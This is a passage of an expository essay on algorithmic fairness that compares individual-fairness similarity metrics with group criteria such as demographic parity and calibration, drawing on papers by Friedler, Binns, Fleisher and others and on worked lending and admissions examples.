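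*Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (Zuo and Khalili, 2026) measures individual fairness and demographic parity in lending when applicants can pay to improve their scores. The lender draws the approval cutoff at random from a distribution with limited density, so the probability of approval rises gradually with the score. A linear program finds the distribution that gives the most accurate decisions, and it can also limit the parity gap.

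The table gives their results on credit scores for Black and non-Hispanic white Americans. The steepest change is the largest ratio, across pairs of people, of the difference in expected outcome to the distance between them.

| Rule | F1 score | Steepest change | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed cutoff | 0.986 | 4.42 | 0.355 |
| One random cutoff, gentlest slope | 0.975 | 0.10 | 0.355 |
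| A fixed cutoff for each group | 0.857 | 21.58 | 0.115 |
| A random cutoff for each group, looser parity limit | 0.818 | 1.00 | 0.114 |
| A random cutoff for each group, tighter parity limit | 0.756 | 1.00 | 0.050 |

The first two rows fit the theorem well. Making the rule more than 40 times gentler caused almost no loss of accuracy and did not change the parity gap. With a slope of 0.1 per unit of credit score, an earthmover distance of about 3.6 units is enough to allow a gap of 0.355. Reducing the gap to 0.050 hurt performance much more, lowering the F1 score to 0.756.

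Zuo and Khalili conclude that their method can improve both kinds of fairness at once. But in the credit data their distance includes race, so two people with the same score and different races are some distance apart. If the races are coded as 0 and 1, they are 1 apart, and a steepest change of 1.00 would let the lender approve one with certainty and refuse the other. The rules that approach parity also use a separate cutoff distribution for each race. In effect, these rules relax the condition between groups, as Dwork and colleagues' first repair does, but without counting the exceptions.

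On law school data, the gentlest random cutoff reduced the steepest change from 3.16 to 0.175 and the parity gap from 0.443 to 0.350, but it also lowered the F1 score from 0.680 to 0.545. A steeper random cutoff raised the parity gap to 0.476. The theorem sets only an upper limit on the gap, so a gentler rule can have a larger gap than a steeper one as long as both gaps stay below their limits.

All such measurements depend on the distance used. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026), in *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, address both criteria with a single method that projects the data into a space where chosen fairness constraints hold. For simplicity, they test it with ordinary distance and ignore the most unequal 1% of pairs when estimating the Lipschitz constant. They warn that a different distance might give different results. In the loan example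 it would, because an evaluation with ordinary distance would show no conflict between parity and individual fairness. The conflict appears only with a metric that counts two applicants as similar when they have the same repayment record but live in different neighbourhoods.

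## The moral assumptions inside a similarity metric

Anyone who calls two loan applicants from different groups similar because their repayment records match is assuming that a record means the same thing in both groups. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) formalizes such assumptions. It separates the qualities a decision-maker would like to judge (the construct space) from the measurements the decision-maker has (the observed space). A college may want students with grit, for example, but have only their scores on a questionnaire about it. The paper defines decisions as fair if people who are close in the construct space get similar outcomes. Nobody can observe that space, so a designer has to assume something about it.

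### Two views of the records

Friedler and colleagues set out two such assumptions, which they call worldviews. Under "what you see is what you get", the distances between people's measurements match the distances between their real qualities (the construct space), apart from a small error. Under "we're all equal", every group has nearly the same distribution of real qualities, as measured by earthmover distance.

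Researchers can rarely tell from data which view is true. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of police who arrest members of one group more often for the same crime. Recorded reoffending then differs between the groups even if actual reoffending doesn't. Researchers usually can't measure actual reoffending, so they must make an assumption about it.

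The right metric depends on the worldview. The four applicants from before have records of 0.9 and 0.7 in S and 0.7 and 0.5 in T. Under the first worldview, the right distance between two applicants is the difference between their records. Under the second, it is the difference after adding back the 0.2 that T's records have lost. Suppose the lender sets each applicant's approval probability equal to their record, either as it stands or corrected.

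| Applicant | Record | Chance, uncorrected | Chance, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, stronger | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| S, weaker | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| T, stronger | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| T, weaker | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Approval rate, S and T | | 80% and 60% | 80% and 80% |

Each rule satisfies the Lipschitz condition under its own metric and breaks it under the other one.

Friedler and colleagues proved a guarantee for each worldview. If measurements are accurate to within 0.05, and a rule reproduces the distances between them to within 0.02, then two equally deserving people get outcomes at most 0.07 apart. If the groups are equal in their underlying traits, a rule that gives them equal outcomes is non-discriminatory, meaning it doesn't distort the distances between groups much more than the distances within them. The second guarantee is hard to use as a number because it divides by a small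 amount of noise that the analyst adds to keep a ratio well defined, so halving the noise doubles the bound.

Using a rule under the wrong worldview does harm. If the groups really differ, forcing equal rates gives members of the better-qualified group worse decisions than they deserve. A rule that follows distorted records reproduces the distortion in its decisions.

"We're all equal" also has two readings, which need different support. The factual reading is that the groups have the same abilities. On the moral reading, the groups differ for reasons outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school, but the decision-maker treats them as equal anyway. Friedler and colleagues use one axiom for both because the mathematics is the same. The difference matters a lot to a lender, because corrected applicants from T repay as often as their counterparts from S on the factual reading.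 On the moral reading they may default more often, and someone has to cover the losses.

Following the economist John Roemer, Friedler and colleagues attribute such disagreements to different views about the age at which opportunities should be equal and when individuals become responsible for their own effort. A college could try to judge applicants' achievement today, their potential at birth, or what they would have achieved with a different class background, and each choice defines a different construct space.

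Friedler and colleagues place Dwork's framework in the first worldview because, they argue, nobody can know the distances between people's real qualities unless the measurements reflect those qualities. That seems too strict, since Dwork and colleagues suggested changing the metric when records fail to show a disadvantaged group's potential, which fits the second worldview much better.

### One moral aim in two forms

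Binns argues that individual and group fairness criteria don't conflict in principle. The argument starts from the maxim behind individual fairness, that like cases should be treated alike. The maxim leaves open which similarities count, so a designer also needs a theory of which differences between people may affect their outcomes.

Binns's main example is luck egalitarianism, the view that inequalities are just only if they don't come from brute luck. A lender can act on this view by requiring equal approval rates. It can also build the view into a metric. If two people have the same exam score and one sat the exam in a second language, the metric can count that person as the stronger candidate. So either kind of criterion can serve the same moral aim, and Binns pairs them up accordingly:

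| Assumed cause of the gap between groups | Individual criterion | Group criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Distance between unadjusted records | Equal calibration |
| Unjust structures | Distance between records adjusted for group | Demographic parity |

On this account, the familiar conflict is between unadjusted distance and parity, which rest on opposite assumptions. Adjusted distance and equal calibration also rest on opposite assumptions, so they conflict too. Equal calibration means that a score corresponds to the same repayment rate in every group, so in this pair the individual criterion, rather than the group criterion, corrects for injustice.

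Binns applies this to a bank in whose data men repay loans more often than women. The bank finds that its clerks were more lenient with men about deadlines, and that women were more often single parents with unpredictable expenses. If it considers these causes unjust, it can adjust women's records before measuring similarity. A man may then lose a loan to a woman with a worse raw record, which is the complaint that individual fairness was supposed to prevent. Binns accepts this, arguing that the man can't call the decision unfair unless he rejects the assumption behind the adjustment.

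With the corrected metric, the lender in the four-applicant example satisfies both parity and the Lipschitz condition, so the formal conflict is gone. The disagreement is now about the choice of metric rather than the choice of criterion. The weaker applicant from S has a 0.7 chance, while an applicant from T with the same record has a 0.9 chance, and the lender can answer a complaint only by defending the 0.2 difference.

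That is still progress, because people can investigate a specific number. The bank can check whether its clerks gave men more time, though it can't learn from its files whether a parent's unpredictable expenses should count against her.

The pairing also works best when injustice explains all of the gap or none of it. Suppose it explains only half of the 0.2. T's corrected records are then 0.8 and 0.6, and a lender that follows them approves 80% of S and 70% of T. Raising everyone in T by another 0.1 would equalize the approval rates, but it would give the stronger applicant from T a 0.9 chance and the weaker applicant from S a 0.7 chance, although the correct distance between them is only 0.1. The right metric reduces the conflict here but doesn't remove it. Binns presents the two assumptions as ends of a spectrum and notes that treating a gap as wholly unjust may sometimes just be the most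 practical choice.

The two criteria in the same row are not interchangeable either, since they may not protect the same people. Suppose strong applicants repay 90% of the time and weak ones 50%, and that 20% of S and 80% of T are strong. A lender could give everyone in S the group's average score, 0.58, but score each member of T individually, at 0.9 if strong or 0.5 if weak. The scores are calibrated in both groups. With a cutoff of 0.6, the lender then refuses every strong applicant from S and approves every strong applicant from T. Binns links unadjusted distance and equal calibration to the same moral view, but only equal calibration allows this outcome.

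Mendez and Kampik (2025), in *Specification, Application, and Operationalization of a Metamodel of Fairness*, also describe individual and group fairness as complementary once a designer has declared each attribute relevant or irrelevant. In their example, six loan applicants form two groups of three, and two members of each group have the relevant attribute. Approving those four satisfies both criteria because the attribute is equally common in both groups. If only one member of the second group had it, the same policy would approve 67% of the first group and 33% of the second. Their follow-up, *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026), still calls reconciling the two an active research challenge.

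### Describing a world without the unfair effects

The causal proposal by Leininger and colleagues goes furthest in removing the trade-off. In their fictitious world, the sensitive attribute has no effects and the groups have the same rate of good outcomes. Equal rates are one of the known exceptions to the theorems showing that group criteria conflict, so equal predictive value, parity and equalized odds can all hold there.

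They approximate it with two methods that move members of one group to the matching rank in the other group's distribution. For the four applicants, this would raise T's records from 0.7 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.7. This gives the same corrected metric as before, now justified by a causal model.

They tested the methods on 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin in 2022, in which lenders had approved 67.9% of white applicants and 48.6% of Black applicants. Models trained and tested on the raw data had a gap of 19.1 percentage points between the two groups' rates of positive predictions. On the adjusted data, the gap was 1.1 points with one method and 0.6 with the other, and the AUC fell only slightly, from 0.716 to 0.712 and 0.713.

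These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The adjustment removes the group difference from the test data as well as the training data, so a small gap is to be expected. Nobody can compare the adjusted records with the fictitious world they are meant to approximate. Leininger and colleagues check them indirectly, by showing that a model trained on raw data scores better on the adjusted data when they force it towards parity. But an adjustment that equalised the groups while favouring the wrong members of one of them could produce the same result.

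To accept the result, a lender has to accept several assumptions:

- Every effect of race on the outcome is unjust. If half of the 0.2 gap in the four records came from free choices, matching ranks would give applicants from T 0.1 too much credit. A variant of the definition allows some effects to remain, but someone has to choose which ones.
- The causal graph is correct, and no unmeasured factor influences several of the variables in it.
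- The designer has listed the right sensitive attributes. The mortgage study treats gender as a background factor and doesn't adjust for it, so any unfair effect of gender survives in its "fair world". Leininger and colleagues acknowledge that gender could count as a sensitive attribute too.

The first and third are moral judgments. Drawing the graph makes them visible, which is an advantage over a metric that someone has adjusted by an unexplained amount, but they are still just as disputable.

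### A metric for every classifier

Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, argues that this dependence on earlier moral judgments disqualifies individual fairness as a definition of fairness. Fleisher compares two universities that each use an algorithm to select students who will succeed. The first trains its algorithm on past decisions that favoured white applicants. This preference makes the algorithm's predictions more accurate, because racism at the university and in the job market holds Black students back. The second adds points to Black applicants' SAT scores to offset possible bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. Its metric treats a white applicant who scored 1400 as similar to a Black applicant who scored 1250.

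A designer can build a metric under which either system counts as fair. Most people see a moral difference between the two, but that difference doesn't come from the idea of similarity. Someone must first decide which uses of race are fair, so it is circular to define fairness as treating similar people similarly.

The point holds for every classifier. Given any classifier M, define the distance between two people as the gap in their treatment:

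d_M(x, y) = D(M(x), M(y)).

If the distance between two people is defined as the distance between a classifier's outputs for them, the Lipschitz condition holds with equality for every pair. This distance also meets all of Dwork and colleagues' requirements. For example, a lender that approves everyone in group T and refuses everyone in group S is perfectly fair under a metric that puts the two groups 1 apart.

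The trick works even with a common type of metric. Suppose the lender approves people with probability 0.5r + 0.5n, where r is the repayment record and n the neighbourhood score. Then d_M is a Mahalanobis distance whose matrix has 0.25 in all four positions, and many algorithms in this field learn metrics of this kind. In a milder case, researchers using the Adult census data derived a metric from the same income labels that the classifier had to predict.

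A claim that a model is individually fair therefore means nothing until its owner names the metric. But any metric under which M passes must be at least as large as d_M for every pair, so the lender has to defend distances at least that large. To justify 0.5r + 0.5n, it must maintain that applicants 1 and 2, with identical repayment records, are at least 0.35 apart because of where they live. The lender also can't derive the metric from its model if someone else fixes the metric before the lender builds the classifier, as Dwork and colleagues wanted.

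Fleisher considers the reply that a metric is a useful way to collect moral judgments that people have already made. Arbiters might answer a few hundred questions, and a learned metric would extend their answers to millions of pairs they never saw. Fleisher finds this promising if the judgments are coherent enough to fit a metric, but the reply gives up the claim that a metric defines fairness. That seems right, because a lender needs to apply a moral judgment consistently far more often than it needs a definition.

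### Similar treatment that wrongs everyone

Fleisher argues that treating similar people similarly isn't enough for fairness, even with the right metric. One counterexample is a college admissions system that rejects everybody. In another, a system gives defendants risk scores that satisfy the Lipschitz condition, and its makers then raise every score by the same large amount. The gaps between scores stay the same, so the condition still holds, but every defendant now looks more dangerous for no reason.

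One reply is that these decisions are wrong without being unfair. This reply assumes that fairness is always a comparison between people, as Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* (2025). If a university rejects a student who later graduates with distinction elsewhere, it may only have misjudged the student. A complaint of unfairness becomes convincing if the university accepted a classmate with lower grades.

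Fleisher anticipates the reply that rejecting every qualified applicant isn't unfair. On many philosophical accounts, fairness requires that a decision be justifiable to the person it affects, and this one isn't. An applicant who called it unfair also wouldn't seem to be misusing the word.

Much of this dispute is about vocabulary. If the two systems are fair but wrong, a designer still needs something besides the Lipschitz condition to rule them out. The original framework uses the loss function, which works well for the college because the college gains nothing by rejecting everybody. It works less well for the defendants, because an agency that isn't penalized for detaining harmless people has no reason to avoid inflated scores.

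### Arbiters with the same bias

Fleisher objects to learned metrics because the people who supply the judgments may be biased. Psychologists have found systematic biases in human judgment, including biases about race and gender that people don't notice in themselves. Collecting more judgments helps only if the people supplying them make different mistakes.

Suppose each arbiter's estimate of a distance has an independent error of about 0.1. The average of 100 estimates is then typically off by about 0.01. But if every arbiter also places people from different groups 0.2 too far apart, the average will be about 0.2 too large no matter how many arbiters answer, and the lender may then treat equally deserving people differently by up to about 0.2. A metric learned from the judgments of people like the former jurors who rated COMPAS defendants could carry such a bias without anyone noticing.

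Fleisher knew of no research on learned metrics that explicitly considered implicit bias. Ilvento comes close by suggesting that a question be repeated with the sensitive attribute removed or changed. This can expose an arbiter who reacts to the word "female" in a file, but may miss one who reacts to a women's college on the CV.

Fleisher recommends using group statistics alongside the metric, because a bias too slight to notice in any one answer can add up to a visible gap across a population. This is good advice, though a gap alone doesn't prove bias. It might reflect biased arbiters or real differences in merit, so the auditor must still choose between worldviews. The gap is still a useful reason to re-examine the arbiters' answers.

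As Fleisher acknowledges, moral philosophy has the same problem because it also relies on people's intuitions about cases. Philosophers handle it by testing intuitions against general principles and revising whichever seems less secure. A designer could do something similar with a learned metric. If the fitted matrix gives weight to neighbourhood and the arbiters agree that neighbourhood shouldn't count, either their answers or their principle has to change.

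### Values without a common scale

The last of Fleisher's objections would rule out any similarity metric for some tasks. An admissions committee has to choose between Bridget and Claire, who have the same grades and the same SAT score of 1300. Bridget has volunteered for charity and Claire has won science competitions. The committee can't decide. Claire then retakes the test and scores 1320, but the committee still can't decide, which seems reasonable. If the two candidates had been equal before, the extra 20 points should have made Claire the better choice. Fleisher concludes that values such as community and intellectual achievement are incommensurable, meaning that no common measure applies to both.

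To show that no metric can capture this, Fleisher adds an ideal student, Alice. The committee can't choose between Bridget and Claire, so they must be equally far from Alice. It still can't choose after the retake, so Bridget and the improved Claire must be equally far from Alice too. That puts the original and improved Claire at the same distance from Alice, but the improved Claire must be closer because her application clearly got better.

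The contradiction depends on treating distance from Alice as a ranking of merit, and treating an inability to choose between two people as a tie in that ranking. Individual fairness requires neither assumption, because its metric only limits how differently the college may treat two people. A metric could place Bridget 0.1 from both versions of Claire and the two versions 0.01 apart. These distances satisfy the triangle inequality without ranking anyone.

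A weaker form of the objection still holds. Somebody has to choose the 0.1, and if charity and science have no common measure, it's hard to see what would make 0.1 more accurate than 0.3. A cautious designer could take the smaller number, but that would force the college to treat quite different people alike. Fleisher suggests replacing the metric with a partial ranking of similarity, but admits that the ranking would constrain decisions less and would have to treat the two versions of Claire as tied. Another option is to collect limits only for the pairs on which people have a firm opinion, as Jung and colleagues did.

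### What people can contest

Group criteria need fewer judgments than a metric, which assigns a number to every pair of people, but they still involve moral choices. Fleisher thinks they avoid the problem of incommensurable values, because they require only knowing who belongs to which group. But someone has to choose the groups, and almost any classifier satisfies parity for some pair of groups, such as people born on odd and even dates. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, therefore looks for moral reasons to object to differences between groups and to decide which groups matter. Stewart (2024), in *The Ideals Program in Algorithmic Fairness*, asks what ideal of fairness each statistical criterion commits its users to. Anti-discrimination law has settled some of these questions, which makes group criteria easier to adopt.

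Fleisher later made a related criticism of group criteria. *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* argues that researchers are wrong to treat statistical criteria as necessary or sufficient conditions for fairness. Fleisher's 2021 paper had already proposed treating a satisfied Lipschitz condition as evidence of fairness that other evidence can outweigh.

Individual fairness is easier to use in a complaint than parity, which takes approval rates for whole groups to prove a violation. Ben-David and colleagues point out that two people are enough to prove a violation of the Lipschitz condition, so a rejected applicant can use a single other applicant as evidence. They also argue that a good criterion should identify which of the two people the decision harmed. The original condition doesn't, though for loans it's easy to add that approval is better than refusal.

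Such a complaint succeeds only if the two people are similar under the metric. Otherwise the applicant has to challenge the metric itself. That is harder when the metric comes from a neural encoder than when the lender has published a matrix. Nobody can tell which features an encoder relies on by inspecting it, so a challenger would have to submit pairs of test files and compare the distances.

Some complaints are beyond what any metric can address. Binns contrasts individual fairness with individual justice, the idea in legal philosophy that each case should be assessed on its own facts. A classifier that satisfies the Lipschitz condition still gives the same chance of a favorable decision to everyone at the same point in the metric, including someone who missed payments because of an illness that the file doesn't mention. Binns argues that, in this respect, individual fairness is a kind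 of group fairness with very small groups. Addressing that person's complaint requires a human with the authority to consider facts that aren't in the data.

Binns treats the legitimacy of a metric's assumptions as a separate question from whether they are correct. A lender could publish its metric and defend every number in it, but still lack the authority to choose those numbers for everyone else. Binns adds that some decision-makers may conclude that they shouldn't use a model at all.
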